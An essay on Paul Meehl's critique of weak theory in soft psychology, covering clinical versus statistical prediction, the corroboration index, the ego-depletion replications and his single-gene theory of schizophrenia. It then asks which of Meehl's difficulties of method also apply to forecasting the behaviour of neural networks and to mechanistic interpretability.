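# Weak theory in soft psychology and mechanistic knowledge of neural networks

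## Paul Meehl on weak theory and clinical prediction

Paul Meehl (1920–2003) was an American clinical psychologist and philosopher of science at the University of Minnesota, and a president of the American Psychological Association. He is best known for two criticisms of his own profession. In the 1950s he gathered evidence that psychologists and psychiatrists who predict a patient's behaviour from their own judgement seldom do better than a simple formula, and often do worse. From the 1960s on he argued that the theories of "soft" psychology (clinical, counselling, personality and social psychology) are weak. They predict only that some difference or correlation exists, not how large it is, and so rule out so few possible results that an experiment can hardly count against them.

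Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, seem better placed than psychologists. They can inspect every number inside a network, and in some cases they have worked out how part of it computes its answer. Does that knowledge let anyone forecast what a whole system will do? Meehl's work helps make this question precise, because he spelled out what a forecast from theory requires and proposed a way to grade one.

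### Judgement against formula

A clinical prediction is a forecast that a person makes by combining the evidence in their head, perhaps after a case conference. A statistical, or actuarial, prediction combines the evidence by a fixed rule, such as an equation, a table or a count of favourable signs. The two methods differ only in how they combine evidence, and both can use the same kinds. For example, an equation can include a psychiatrist's impression coded as a number, and a clinician can consider a test score when making a judgment.

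The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl found for *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) dates from 1928. The sociologist Burgess listed 21 facts about each of 3,000 parolees in Illinois, such as the crime, the sentence, age and earlier offences, and counted how many of those facts experts regarded as favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also judged the parolees' prospects. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable fraction of the cases undecided. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of freshmen's grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus interest and personality tests, an eight-page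 personal form and an interview with the student. They did as well as the equation for women and worse for men.

Meehl's 1954 book on the subject reviewed about 20 such studies. In his 1957 article *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, he counted 27. The statistical method was better in 17 of them, the two methods were about equal in 10, and the clinician was better in none.

Four decades later, Grove and Meehl reported a much larger review, with 136 studies and 617 separate comparisons. It covered medical diagnosis, success in training, parole violation and the bankruptcy of firms. They admitted a study only if both methods had the same information or one had a subset of the other's, and the formula never had more information than the clinician. They called a result decisive when the gap was about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula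 did better in 64 studies, the two were roughly level in 64, and the clinician did better in 8. Those 8 studies had no subject matter or type of clinician in common.

Grove and Meehl describe this literature as almost wholly consistent, which is fair only if ties count in the formula's favor. They count ties this way because a formula is usually cheaper. Without that rule, the results support a narrower claim, that clinicians clearly outperformed the formula in about one study in seventeen, although in most of the studies they had more information than the formula used. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout propose a general rule for social prediction, that a formula given the same evidence as an expert is at least as reliable and typically more so. They also apply the point to wine, citing a formula that accounted for 83% of the variance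 in the auction price of mature Bordeaux and did better than expert tasters.

### The first atomic bomb

All of these comparisons concern events that recur. There have been thousands of parolees and freshmen, so someone can build a table of past outcomes. Meehl's 1957 article also discusses the first atomic bomb, for which no such table could exist. Physicists could still predict what would happen by deriving it from nuclear theory.

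Two conditions made that possible. The physicists had a rigorously formulated theory, so anyone who did the calculation would get the same result. They also knew the exact state of the particular system, including its material, amount and arrangement. Without either, the forecast would fail. Someone who knows mechanics perfectly still cannot predict a throw of dice without knowing how the dice left the hand, and that information is of little use to someone who knows no mechanics.

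Meehl says clinical psychology lacks both adequate theory and adequate knowledge of the individual. *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (Meehl, 1978) calls the life history in an ordinary medical chart "so thin and spotty and selective as to border on the ludicrous" as a basis for causal understanding. In a lecture, Meehl (1998) drew on his many years of psychoanalytic practice and attributed the difficulty of interpreting what a patient says to the lack of adequate quantification. He added that the human mind can explain almost anything. If an analyst can explain a patient's anger and could have explained the patient's calm equally well, the theory did not help predict which would occur.

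The 136 studies show that people combine evidence badly. They do not prove that clinical theories are weak, which is a separate problem with a separate remedy. A formula that predicts parole outcomes or grades contains no real theory of crime or learning, only weights on a few facts, so its greater accuracy is evidence about how the facts are weighed. Research on judgement has found that people neglect how common an outcome is to begin with, rely too much on vivid details, and rate the same file differently on different days. Grove and Meehl draw on mathematics, research on judgement and cognitive science to explain why one should expect the formula to do better, and their detailed findings fit that explanation. Formulas with fitted weights did best, plain unweighted sums did less well, and a clinician's years of schooling or experience made little or no difference.

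Weak theory does help explain, though, why clinicians mostly failed to make better forecasts even with the extra information they had in most of the studies. Somebody with a strong theory could have used the interview or the family history to improve the forecast, much as a physicist can use one more measurement. Replacing judgement with a statistical table fixes the poor combining of information, but it doesn't strengthen the theory, and no table will cover an event of a new kind. Predicting such an event takes a theory as strong as those in physics, and Meehl's later work is largely about how to tell whether a theory is that strong.

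### Why better experiments made the tests easier

In 1978, Meehl wrote that theories in soft psychology usually fade away without being refuted. Enthusiasm comes first, then mixed results, then excuses for the failures, and finally people lose interest. One of his examples is the "risky shift", the idea that groups take bigger risks than individuals. A reviewer who went through 196 papers from the 1960s concluded that, after ten years of research, nobody knew how the risk-taking of real groups compared with that of individuals.

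Meehl thought the subject matter was partly to blame (he listed twenty difficulties in studying the human mind), but he also blamed the standard method of testing, which he described in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (Meehl, 1967). A psychologist derives from a theory that one group will score higher than another on some measure. The psychologist then tests samples from both groups and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as big as the observed one if the two populations did not differ, an assumption called the null hypothesis. If this would happen less than, say, one time in twenty, the psychologist rejects the null hypothesis and counts the result in favour of the theory.

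In psychology the null hypothesis is practically always false. Children's speed at naming colours, for example, will differ at least slightly with their fathers' religion, because religion goes with social class, and class with vocabulary and the wish to please a teacher. Meehl and David Lykken analysed data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors, covering 45 miscellaneous variables such as birth order, club membership and interest in woodworking. Of all the possible pairs of variables, 91% showed a statistically significant relationship. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), where Meehl returned to these data, mentions a link between the shop courses boys preferred and which Lutheran synod they belonged to. By then he called this background of real but uninformative correlation the crud factor.

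Meehl imagines drawing theories from one urn and experiments from another and pairing them at random, so that no theory has any bearing on its experiment. Some true difference exists in nearly every experiment, and about half the time it lies in the direction the theory predicted. A crude experiment with few subjects will miss many of these differences, so a worthless theory often fails to get a significant result. Better experiments miss fewer differences, which makes the test easier to pass. In the limit, they detect every difference, and the worthless theory succeeds about half the time.

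In physics the same improvement has the opposite effect. More precise measurement makes a false theory less likely to pass, because the theory predicts a number and researchers test whether the measurement departs from it. Suppose a quantity could lie anywhere between 0 and 100 and a theory predicts 40. If the instrument is accurate to within 10 either way, a baseless guess survives about one time in five. If it is accurate to within 1, the guess survives about one time in fifty.

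In a blog post, *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), a statistician admits that it took more than three readings to catch the point of Meehl's argument, and notes that Meehl identified the problem without offering much of a solution. Meehl conceded that the argument is less compelling when the investigator randomly assigns subjects to treatments, though he still expected almost any treatment to have at least some tiny effect. He also aimed it only at explanatory theories. *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) exempts purely practical generalisations, such as whether a certain response to an inkblot test predicts suicide. The question there is whether the sign works, however poor the theory behind it. Meehl was therefore consistent in championing formulas while attacking significance tests, because a regularity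 that is useful for prediction need not support any account of its causes.

One fairly obvious way around the 1967 argument is to demand several directional predictions at once. *Nudging aside Meehl's paradox* reviews earlier attempts at a solution and adds its own, and the idea of multiple predictions has been part of that dispute. A worthless theory has a one in 32 chance of correctly predicting five independent directions. But if nearly everything in soft psychology correlates with nearly everything else, five predictions about related traits are not independent and may amount to one or two. According to *Crud (Re)Defined* (2020), researchers now also often invoke the crud factor to dismiss effects that are significant but minute.

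### Rain in April

Meehl's remedy was riskier predictions, and he liked to explain risk with weather forecasts. In the 1967 paper, a meteorologist "successfully" predicts rain on the 17th of April in a place where it rains on half the days of that month. The 1978 version compares increasingly precise forecasts. Nobody is impressed by a theory that predicts rain some time next April, or more rain in April than in May, however statistically significant the result. A theory that predicts which days it will rain deserves attention, and if it also predicts the amount for each day and comes close, people will start to take it very seriously. The 1990 version states the principle that a theory earns credit by predicting facts that would be improbable without it.

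A risky prediction is one that is stated before the result is known and would probably fail if the theory were false. The clearest case is a point prediction, which names a particular number or a narrow range around it. Meehl would also settle for predictions that are less precise than a number but more specific than a direction, such as ranges, rankings, the shape of a curve or the location of its peak. He thought psychology could make numerical predictions too, as his own genetic theory of schizophrenia shows.

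### What else has to be true

A theory on its own predicts nothing observable. Meehl's 1990 paper on research summaries gives the example of a psychologist who believes that introverts and extraverts differ in how much they want company when under stress. To test this, the psychologist falsely tells some students that they failed a mid-term exam, then has them tell stories about ambiguous pictures and scores the stories for a wish to be with others. Besides the theory, the prediction depends on the assumptions that the false grade makes students anxious, that such stories reveal a wish for company, and that nothing else interferes. But an excellent student might react with anger at an obvious clerical error, and a poor student might barely react at all.

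Claims of this kind are auxiliary assumptions. In a handout for a talk, Meehl (2003), in *Causal and inferential relations between substantive theory, statistical hypothesis, and observational data*, gives the whole structure in one line:

(T · Tₐᵤₓ · Cₚ · Aᵢ · Cₙ) → (O₁ ⊃ O₂)

T is the theory under test. Tₐᵤₓ stands for other theories the experiment relies on, and Aᵢ for assumptions about instruments. Cₚ is the *ceteris paribus* clause, the claim that other things are equal. Cₙ covers the particular conditions of the experiment, including the assumption that the investigator did what the write-up reports. The dots mean "and". If all of these hold, then whenever we observe O₁ (a student of a certain type, under stress) we will also observe O₂ (stories of a certain kind).

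When O₁ occurs and O₂ does not, at least one item on the left must be false, but we can't deduce which. Four independent auxiliaries that are each 80% likely to hold have only a 41% chance of all holding, so a failed prediction may be only weak evidence against T. Meehl complained in 1967 that an energetic researcher can defend a theory this way for a whole career, blaming one auxiliary after another in a long series of linked experiments that never put the theory at risk of refutation.

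But every science adjusts its auxiliary assumptions, and physicists would be foolish to drop a good theory each time an instrument malfunctioned. *Appraising and Amending Theories* sets out Meehl's rule for when such adjustments are legitimate, which he adapted from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Scientists may protect a theory's core and blame an auxiliary assumption if the theory already has "money in the bank", meaning a record of risky predictions that came true or nearly so. The adjustment should also grow out of the theory's own content and lead to new predictions that survive testing. A theory that has only succeeded in predicting the direction of effects has a very weak record, so there is correspondingly little reason to protect it this way.

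### A score for predictions

To put a number on such a record Meehl proposed the corroboration index. Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, gives the formula from the 1990 article:

corroboration index = closeness × intolerance

closeness = 1 − (deviation ÷ Spielraum)

intolerance = 1 − (tolerance ÷ Spielraum)

The *Spielraum* (German for "room to move") is the range of values that were plausible before anyone consulted the theory. Tolerance is the width of the range that the theory allows. Deviation is the distance from the observed value to the nearest edge of that range, or zero if the observed value falls inside it. A theory scores 1 if it predicts a single value and the observed value matches it.

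Two theories might make different predictions about the correlation between a pair of traits. A correlation can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the Spielraum can be set at 2. The first theory predicts only that the correlation is positive. It tolerates values from 0 to 1, a width of 1, so its intolerance is 1 − 1/2 = .50. The second predicts a correlation between .45 and .55. It tolerates a width of .10, so its intolerance is 1 − .10/2 = .95. If the study finds .50, both theories are right and have a closeness of 1, so their scores are .50 and .95. If the study finds .60, the second theory is wrong by .05. Its closeness drops to 1 − .05/2 = .975 and its score to .93, which is still far above the first theory's .50, even though the first theory's prediction was correct.

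| Observed correlation | Score for "positive" | Score for "between .45 and .55" |
|---|---|---|
| .50 | .50 | .95 |
| .60 | .50 | .93 |
| .05 | .50 | .76 |
| −.40 | .40 | .55 |

The first two rows match Meehl's view that a narrow miss should count for more than a hit that was hard to avoid. The lower rows are harder to accept. A theory that predicted a sizable positive correlation still scores .55 when the observed correlation is clearly negative, which is more than the weak theory scores for a correct prediction.

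Part of the fault lies with the Spielraum. If earlier research had already shown that the correlation must lie between 0 and .60, "positive" would exclude nothing and score 0 whatever the result, while the narrow prediction would score .83 for a hit and only .28 if the study found .05. These values are much more sensible, but they depend on somebody's judgement of what was plausible beforehand. Meehl allowed for that (the limits may come from the definition of a scale, from physical facts or from background knowledge), and he thought of the index as rough and tentative. The rest of the fault lies with the index itself. In the dissertation *Risky Predictions, Damn Strange Coincidences, and Theory Appraisal*, Hogarty found that intolerance had the strongest influence on the index's average value, and that the theory's closeness to the truth was not a strong influence. The index is a good way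 to grade how much a prediction risked but a poor measure of whether the theory is true. Meehl meant the score to be averaged over many tests and reported with the number of tests.

### Neural networks, their parts and the whole

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Its basic part, the unit or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer, called its activations, are the inputs to the next. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, the input is text split into short pieces called tokens, and the output is a probability for each token that might come next. Such a model can have hundreds of billions of weights.

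A training program sets these weights, starting from random values. It runs the network on some examples, compares the outputs with the right answers and computes a single number, the loss, which is high when the outputs are bad. It then works out which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves each one a small step that way. This is gradient descent, and a training run repeats it many thousands of times on fresh batches of data. For a language model, the right answer is the token that came next in the text. Developers usually then train the model further on smaller sets of examples, or on ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests.

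Neural networks are an odd case under Meehl's two conditions, because knowledge of the system's state is about as good as it could be but theory is weak. A researcher who holds a network's weights has a complete record of it, whereas a clinician has only a thin chart on a patient. She can copy the network, run it again on exactly the same input, change one weight and see what follows. But no one can tell from a list of a hundred billion numbers how the network will behave, and running it to find out is an observation, much as giving a patient a test is.

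Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply the missing theory by explaining a trained network's behaviour through its internal computations. Researchers typically identify a circuit, a set of connected parts that carries out a particular computation. They typically test the explanation by ablation, removing or overwriting a part to see whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Such explanations can be risky in Meehl's full sense, because someone who understands how a small network adds two numbers can predict which sums it will get wrong once a given part is removed.

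A forecast about a whole system may concern how a model will act across all its users' requests, how further training will change it, or what the next, larger model will be able to do. Making such a forecast from a circuit requires assuming that the circuit does the same job on inputs nobody has examined, that no other part of the network overrides it or substitutes for it, and that later training leaves it alone. In Meehl's formula, these assumptions belong with the auxiliaries and the *ceteris paribus* clause. Any of them may be less certain than the finding about the circuit, and a failed forecast will not show which one was wrong.

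## Two theories in psychology, one vague and one numerical

Psychologists have already argued at length over a prediction that failed without showing which assumption was wrong. The prediction came from ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply of mental energy. Roy Baumeister and his colleagues introduced the theory in 1998, and it soon became one of the most influential in social psychology. They proposed that a person who has just used self-control will have less of it for the next task, even if the two tasks are otherwise unrelated.

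*The Strength Model of Self-Control*, a 2007 summary, compares self-control to a muscle that tires with exertion. It applies the idea to eating, drinking, spending, sexuality, intelligent thought, choices and dealings with other people. It also names blood glucose as an important component of the energy self-control uses, and adds that motivation can temporarily block the tiring effect.

To test the theory, experimenters give half the participants a first task that demands self-control and the other half an easier version, then give everybody the same second task. The theory predicts that the first group will do worse on the second task, but not how much worse. It also doesn't specify how long or hard the first task must be, how fast the energy returns or which pairs of tasks should show the effect most clearly. If the first group does badly, the theory can attribute the result to low energy,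 but the clause about motivation also lets it explain a good result, since the group may have been motivated.

### Large replications

Psychologists often report the gap between two groups as *d*, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. In 2010 Martin Hagger and his colleagues combined the existing experiments on ego depletion in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, and found an average *d* of 0.62. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than a randomly chosen person from the other group about two times in three. Later meta-analyses cast doubt on the size and even the existence of the effect, and found signs of bias in the evidence. Journals publish experiments that find an effect more readily than those that don't, so an average of published results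 tends to be too high.

One remedy is for many laboratories to run the same experiment, with the analysis fixed in advance, and to count every result. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, did this with a standard procedure. Dang, Barker and colleagues (2021), in *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, used the Stroop task to tire people, who had to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They then measured how well people could avoid glancing at a flash on the screen.

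The largest of these projects came from supporters of the theory. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, asked specialists to nominate tasks that represented the theory well, and had the participating laboratories rate them. In 20 laboratories, everyone began by crossing out each letter "e" on a page. The depletion group then had to follow new rules that depended on the neighbouring vowels, while the others kept the original rule. Everyone then tried to trace three figures without lifting the pen, two of which were impossible, and the experimenters recorded how long people persisted and how many sheets they used. In the other 16 laboratories, people wrote for five minutes about a recent trip, and the depletion group had to avoid every word containing an A or an N. Everyone then answered questions such as how many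 seeds there are in a watermelon.

| Replication | Laboratories | Participants | *d* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 (−0.07 to 0.15) |
| Dang and colleagues | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 (statistically significant) |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) |

At a *d* of 0.06, a random person from the depleted group does worse than a random person from the control group about 52 times in 100. Some analyses give a slightly larger *d*. Dang and colleagues got 0.16 after leaving out people who might have answered at random. Vohs and colleagues excluded 30% of their participants under rules set beforehand. With everyone included, they got 0.08, which was statistically significant.

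The theory's prediction carried little risk because it was only that the depleted group would do worse. An effect of 0.08 therefore counts as a success, just as 0.62 did. Vohs and colleagues also tested a more definite hypothesis, an effect of about 0.30, and found the data 4.4 times more likely if there was no effect. They chose 0.30 as a rough midpoint between the 0.62 of the meta-analysis and the 0.04 of the first replication, since the theory did not supply a number.

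The harder task did not produce more depletion either. Participants found writing without A and N far more effortful than ordinary writing (*d* = 3.09), while the new crossing-out rules made a modest difference in effort (0.46). The effect on the second task was 0.01 after the writing and 0.12 after the crossing out. This is weak evidence against a link between effort and depletion, because the laboratories used different second tasks and the difference between the two effects is small enough to be due to chance. Vohs and colleagues had expected effects of equal size, and they note that existing accounts generally don't indicate whether or how depletion depends on the tasks used.

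### Amendments and replies

Besides the risky shift, Meehl's other example of a theory that faded away was "level of aspiration", meaning how much people demand or expect of themselves. When he was a student in the late 1930s and early 1940s, the journals were full of it, and it was supposed to explain everything from mental illness to politics. No one refuted it, but when Meehl checked recent textbooks for his 1978 article, they either gave it a couple of sentences or didn't mention it. Ego depletion has gone through the enthusiasm, mixed results and amendments that he described, but its supporters have not lost interest.

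The theory at first held that the energy for self-control runs out like fuel. Its main amendment came after experimenters found that depleted people could still perform well if offered a good enough incentive. Supporters then decided that the mind holds back to conserve its remaining energy. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) concluded that the model needed updating, but that a revised version fitted the evidence better than any available alternative. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review, describes the theory as refined to include conservation and extended to decision making, planning and initiative.

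Under the rule that Meehl adapted from Lakatos, such a change is legitimate if it leads to new predictions that hold up. This change has led to at least one new prediction, that people who make the extra effort for a reward will be more depleted afterwards. Baumeister reports finding this, but the prediction again specifies only the direction of the effect. The amended theory also rules out less than the original, since it is consistent with depleted people doing badly or, with enough incentive, doing well.

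Supporters also blamed the tasks. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister recalls suggesting several procedures to the organisers of the 2016 study, who rejected them all because they wanted something quick that a computer could administer. He then passed along a computer task he knew little about, and they used a shortened version. He argues that depletion is a kind of fatigue, so a short task shouldn't be expected to produce much of it. Discover's *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?* grants that researchers had used the task less than older ones, but doubts that Baumeister and Vohs would have questioned it if the results had been positive. The complaint is weaker against the 36-laboratory study, because specialists had approved its tasks in advance.

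Baumeister's best reply is that a replication tests the theory only if it actually depletes people, and that most failed replications did not. He cites Junhua Dang's reanalysis of the 2016 data, which found the predicted effect to the extent that participants were depleted, though that extent was limited. The study by Vohs and colleagues gives him some support. Its depletion group reported much more effort than the other group but only a little more fatigue (3.29 against 2.89 on a seven-point scale), and the effect was larger among those who reported more fatigue. But participants rated their fatigue after the second task, so doing badly on it may have affected their ratings. The more tired participants may also have differed in other ways, since the experimenters didn't assign people to different levels of fatigue.

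He also points to a 2025 study by Dang, Xiao and colleagues, in which several dozen researchers on different continents ran the same preregistered experiment. He says the effect they found was well above those in most multi-laboratory replications in social psychology. If stronger manipulations keep producing larger effects, the explanation of the earlier failures will gain some support. But its supporters would need to say beforehand how long a task, or how much reported fatigue, is enough to deplete participants. Otherwise they can explain any failure by saying the participants were not depleted.

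His other arguments are weaker. He counts hundreds of significant findings in the predicted direction and almost none in the opposite one, and says that luck would have produced equal numbers. That doesn't follow if researchers and journals prefer results in the expected direction. He also says that an earlier multi-laboratory study "worked beautifully", apparently the one with 12 laboratories, where the effect was about a sixth of the 2010 average.

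Vohs and colleagues leave three possibilities open: there is no effect, the evidence is still inconclusive, or there is a small effect that may depend on fatigue. That is a fair summary of the three replications, which together tested more than 7,000 participants. The replications make a medium-sized effect from ordinary laboratory tasks very unlikely, but the theory never predicted an effect of that size.

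### A single gene

Meehl's own theory of schizophrenia made much riskier predictions. He conjectured that one dominant gene causes a fault in the nervous system, which he called schizotaxia. Through social learning, people with this fault develop a type of personality called schizotypy, and some of them go on to develop schizophrenia. Because the gene is dominant, one copy is enough to cause the fault. A parent with one copy passes it to each child with a probability of one half, so about half of a patient's brothers and sisters should have it. About 12% of patients' parents, siblings and children had diagnosable schizophrenia, so Meehl inferred that roughly a quarter of carriers become ill.

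Most carriers would therefore never receive a diagnosis, and a researcher would need some other way of detecting them. Meehl suggested a test sign, such as a neurological result or a pattern of answers on a personality test, that carriers show more often than other people. If *pₛ* is the rate of the sign among carriers (the true-positive rate) and *pₙ* the rate among everyone else (the false-positive rate), the theory predicts how often patients' parents will show it. Each patient must have inherited the gene from a parent. If one parent in each couple carries it, then half of all the parents are carriers, and the rate among them is

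*p₊ = ½pₛ + ½pₙ*

Meehl gave no values, but suppose that 80% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers show the sign. The predicted rate is then .40 + .05 = .45. The rate among siblings should be the same. About a quarter of grandparents, aunts and uncles should carry the gene, so their predicted rate is .20 + .075 = .275.

Meehl noted that the theory has a still stronger consequence, that at least one parent in every couple must be a carrier. Using the same illustrative rates, and assuming that whether one parent shows the sign doesn't affect whether the other does, we can work out how the couples should divide. If there were no such gene and each parent had a 45% chance of showing the sign, the overall rate would be the same, but the couples would divide quite differently.

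| Parents who show the sign | One dominant gene | No gene, same overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18% | 30% |
| One | 74% | 50% |
| Both | 8% | 20% |

Even with an allowance for error, say .40 to .50 for the overall rate, the prediction rules out nine tenths of the possible values, so a hit would score .90 on the corroboration index. The prediction that depleted people will do worse rules out half.

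### Where the .80 and .10 come from

The figure of .45 depends on several auxiliary assumptions. The patients must really have schizophrenia, the researchers must have identified the right relatives, and the rates of .80 and .10 must be correct for the people tested. The rates are the hardest to establish, because nobody knows which healthy people carry the gene.

Meehl proposed to estimate the true-positive rate from groups of presumed carriers, such as recovered patients, students who took the test as freshmen and later fell ill, and healthy identical twins of patients. Each group is unrepresentative in its own way. A patient's healthy twin, for example, shares any genes that make illness more likely in a carrier, but something in the twin's life must also have been protective. These influences would push the test result in opposite directions, and Meehl saw no way to work out the net effect.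 The false-positive rate is also hard to estimate, because any group of apparently normal people will include some undiagnosed carriers.

If only 60% of the carriers among the parents showed the sign, the predicted rate would drop from .45 to .35. A researcher who found .35 could then keep the genetic theory and attribute the mismatch to the estimate. Meehl admitted that he would reason this way. He would count a correct number in the theory's favour but would not necessarily give up the theory after a wrong one. He largely shared the philosopher Karl Popper's view of refutation, and he acknowledged that his reasoning looks like the "heads I win, tails you lose" that Popper had condemned in astrologers and psychoanalysts.

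His defence was that a correct number is hard to get by accident. Two errors could cancel to produce one match. If 60% of carriers show the sign but 70% of the parents are carriers, the rate is .42 + .03 = .45, exactly as predicted, although the gene theory and the estimate are both wrong. But the gene theory and the validity of a psychological test have little to do with each other, so there is no reason for their errors to cancel, and they would have to cancel again for each further prediction. If the 70% were spread among the parents at random, for instance, neither parent would show the sign in 30% of couples instead of the predicted 18%. Meehl therefore argued that when several such numbers come out right, they support the theory, the test and the diagnoses together.

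He also wanted to check the auxiliaries separately. He and Robert Golden worked out how certain statistics should be related if their assumptions about a hidden group were true, so that a mismatch would be a sign of a mistake. They tested the method by using three scales of a personality questionnaire to infer people's sex, which they already knew. Meehl called the results most encouraging.

### What geneticists found

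When Meehl wrote this, nobody could search the genomes of thousands of patients. Geneticists have since compared the DNA of tens of thousands of people who have schizophrenia with that of people who don't, and have not found a gene of the kind he proposed. The inherited risk is spread over a great many parts of the genome. Researchers have located hundreds of these, and the common variants in them typically raise the risk very slightly. Some rare mutations raise it a lot, but each accounts for only a small fraction of patients.

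Genetic studies could hardly have missed Meehl's gene if it existed. Every patient would carry it, but only about 4% of the population would, if about 1% of people develop schizophrenia and a quarter of carriers do. Modern studies can detect variants whose frequency differs between patients and other people by only a percentage point or two. Even if different families had different mutations in the gene, studies of affected families would have repeatedly traced the illness to the same place on the same chromosome. A single gene could still matter in some families, but that gives up the claim about every patient's parents, which produced the .45.

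The conjecture is therefore false as a general account of schizophrenia, but it was still a strong theory in Meehl's sense, because it made specific predictions about patients' families that could turn out to be wrong. The DNA evidence that refuted it also avoided the most doubtful auxiliary assumptions, because it required no estimate of how often carriers show a sign on a personality test. Some version of ego depletion, by contrast, may well be true, since people do get tired, but its supporters have yet to name a result that would make them give it up.

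### The theory crisis

Since 2019, psychologists have been debating whether their field has a "theory crisis". In *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, Oude Maatman (2025) attributes the current debate to Oberauer and Lewandowsky. Their complaint, which resembles Meehl's, is that when a prediction fails, researchers keep the theory and blame auxiliary assumptions they often never examined. Many who agree recommend formal modelling, or restating a verbal theory as mathematics or a computer program, as Robinaugh and colleagues have done for a theory of panic disorder.

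Other psychologists think that exact, testable theories are the wrong thing to demand, or that it is too soon to demand them. Van Rooij and Baggio deny that poor testability is the main problem. They say that psychologists are obsessed with effects and should look for explanations that are plausible before anyone tests them. Eronen and colleagues argue that many areas of psychology still lack the clear concepts, robust phenomena and valid measurements that a useful formula needs. For example, one could easily write an equation for ego depletion in which energy falls by a fixed amount for each unit of effort and recovers at a fixed rate. But without an agreed unit of effort or a measure of the energy, one could adjust the equation to fit a *d* of 0.04 or 0.62.

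Oude Maatman concludes that formal modelling is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve the crisis, since a weak theory written as an equation need not be any stronger. The article also points out that someone who tried to measure the brightness of stars by looking at Christmas lights on the ceiling would learn nothing about the stars, even if the answer happened to be right. It is right that a successful prediction doesn't support a theory if the measurement is invalid, but Meehl's argument about coincidence was that an invalid measurement is unlikely to keep giving the right answer. It therefore takes several correct numbers, preferably of different kinds, to remove doubt about the measurement.

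Meehl's example lends some support to the view that the standard is too high for psychology. Only the one half in his formula came from theory, and he took it from genetics. The two quantities that concerned psychology, the rates at which carriers and other people show the sign, had to be measured.

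## Meehl's twenty difficulties and the study of neural networks

Psychology's subject matter may make exact theory too much to expect. Meehl listed twenty features of human beings that make them hard to study scientifically. Each could excuse a weak theory, so it matters how many also apply to neural networks.

Five of Meehl's difficulties have no clear counterpart in networks: inheritance through many genes, culture, human purposes, rule-following, and abilities that only humans have, such as laughing. The table covers the other fifteen, using his numbering.

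| Difficulty | In people | In neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown critical events (8) | Nobody recorded the decisive moments | Removed, if developers keep the log |
| Ethical limits (20) | The most telling experiments would be immoral | Removed in the laboratory |
| Nuisance variables (9) | Researchers can't hold other influences constant | Eased: they can change one factor at a time |
| Random walk (12) | Luck at many small turning points | Eased: they can replay the same luck |
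| Individual differences (4) | Traits differ in organisation as well as strength | Eased: exact copies exist |
| Unique histories (7) | Each life needs its own reconstruction | Eased: the history is on file |
| Units of measurement (3) | Traits have no agreed scale | Eased for the loss, kept for abilities |
| Number of variables (13) | Many influences interact | Kept: billions of weights, though all readable |
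| Response classes (1) | It is unclear what counts as the same behaviour | Kept |
| Kinds of situation (2) | No agreed way to classify or sample them | Kept |
| Context-dependent statistics (15) | Correlations change with the setting | Kept |
| Open concepts (16) | Key terms have no fixed definition | Kept |
| Divergent causality (6) | Small differences grow | Kept, mainly early in training |
| Feedback loops (10) | People change the conditions they respond to | Added once a system is in use |
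| Self-speeding processes (11) | An effect strengthens its own cause | Added once a system is in use |

### What a full record removes

Meehl's example of a critical event is the look on a father's face when his seven-year-old child innocently told an off-colour joke at dinner. A patient might spend 500 hours in psychoanalysis without recovering it. When a network is trained, no such event is lost if the developer keeps the records. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that "nothing about the learning process is hidden". Researchers know the rule that updates the weights, and they can record every weight, activation and loss value during training.

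In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) used this with small language models. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs at each size and 154 saved copies of the model from each run. Two of the fifty runs ended with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. The loss had spiked during both of these runs and in none of the others. The training records give only the time of the trouble, not its cause, but a psychologist who wonders why one of ten similar patients did badly has nothing comparable.

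Luck is another of Meehl's difficulties. If one identical twin has schizophrenia, the other has it only a little more than half the time, yet researchers who looked for systematic differences between such twins found very little. Meehl suspected that the difference often came from a series of small accidents, such as whether a girlfriend agreed to go out on a certain evening. Nobody can rerun a twin's life with the same accidents. In neural network training, chance enters mainly through the starting weights and the order of the data, which a program generates from a number called the random seed. With the same seed and some care about the hardware, researchers can repeat a run exactly, then repeat it again with one thing changed.

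Researchers can also run experiments on a network that would be unethical to run on a person. One of Meehl's examples of an immoral experiment is testing whether some pattern of family life could make anyone manic-depressive. A researcher can train a network on deliberately bad examples, or damage a copy, and then discard it. Ethical limits still apply when an experiment exposes people to the network or gives it the means to do harm outside the laboratory.

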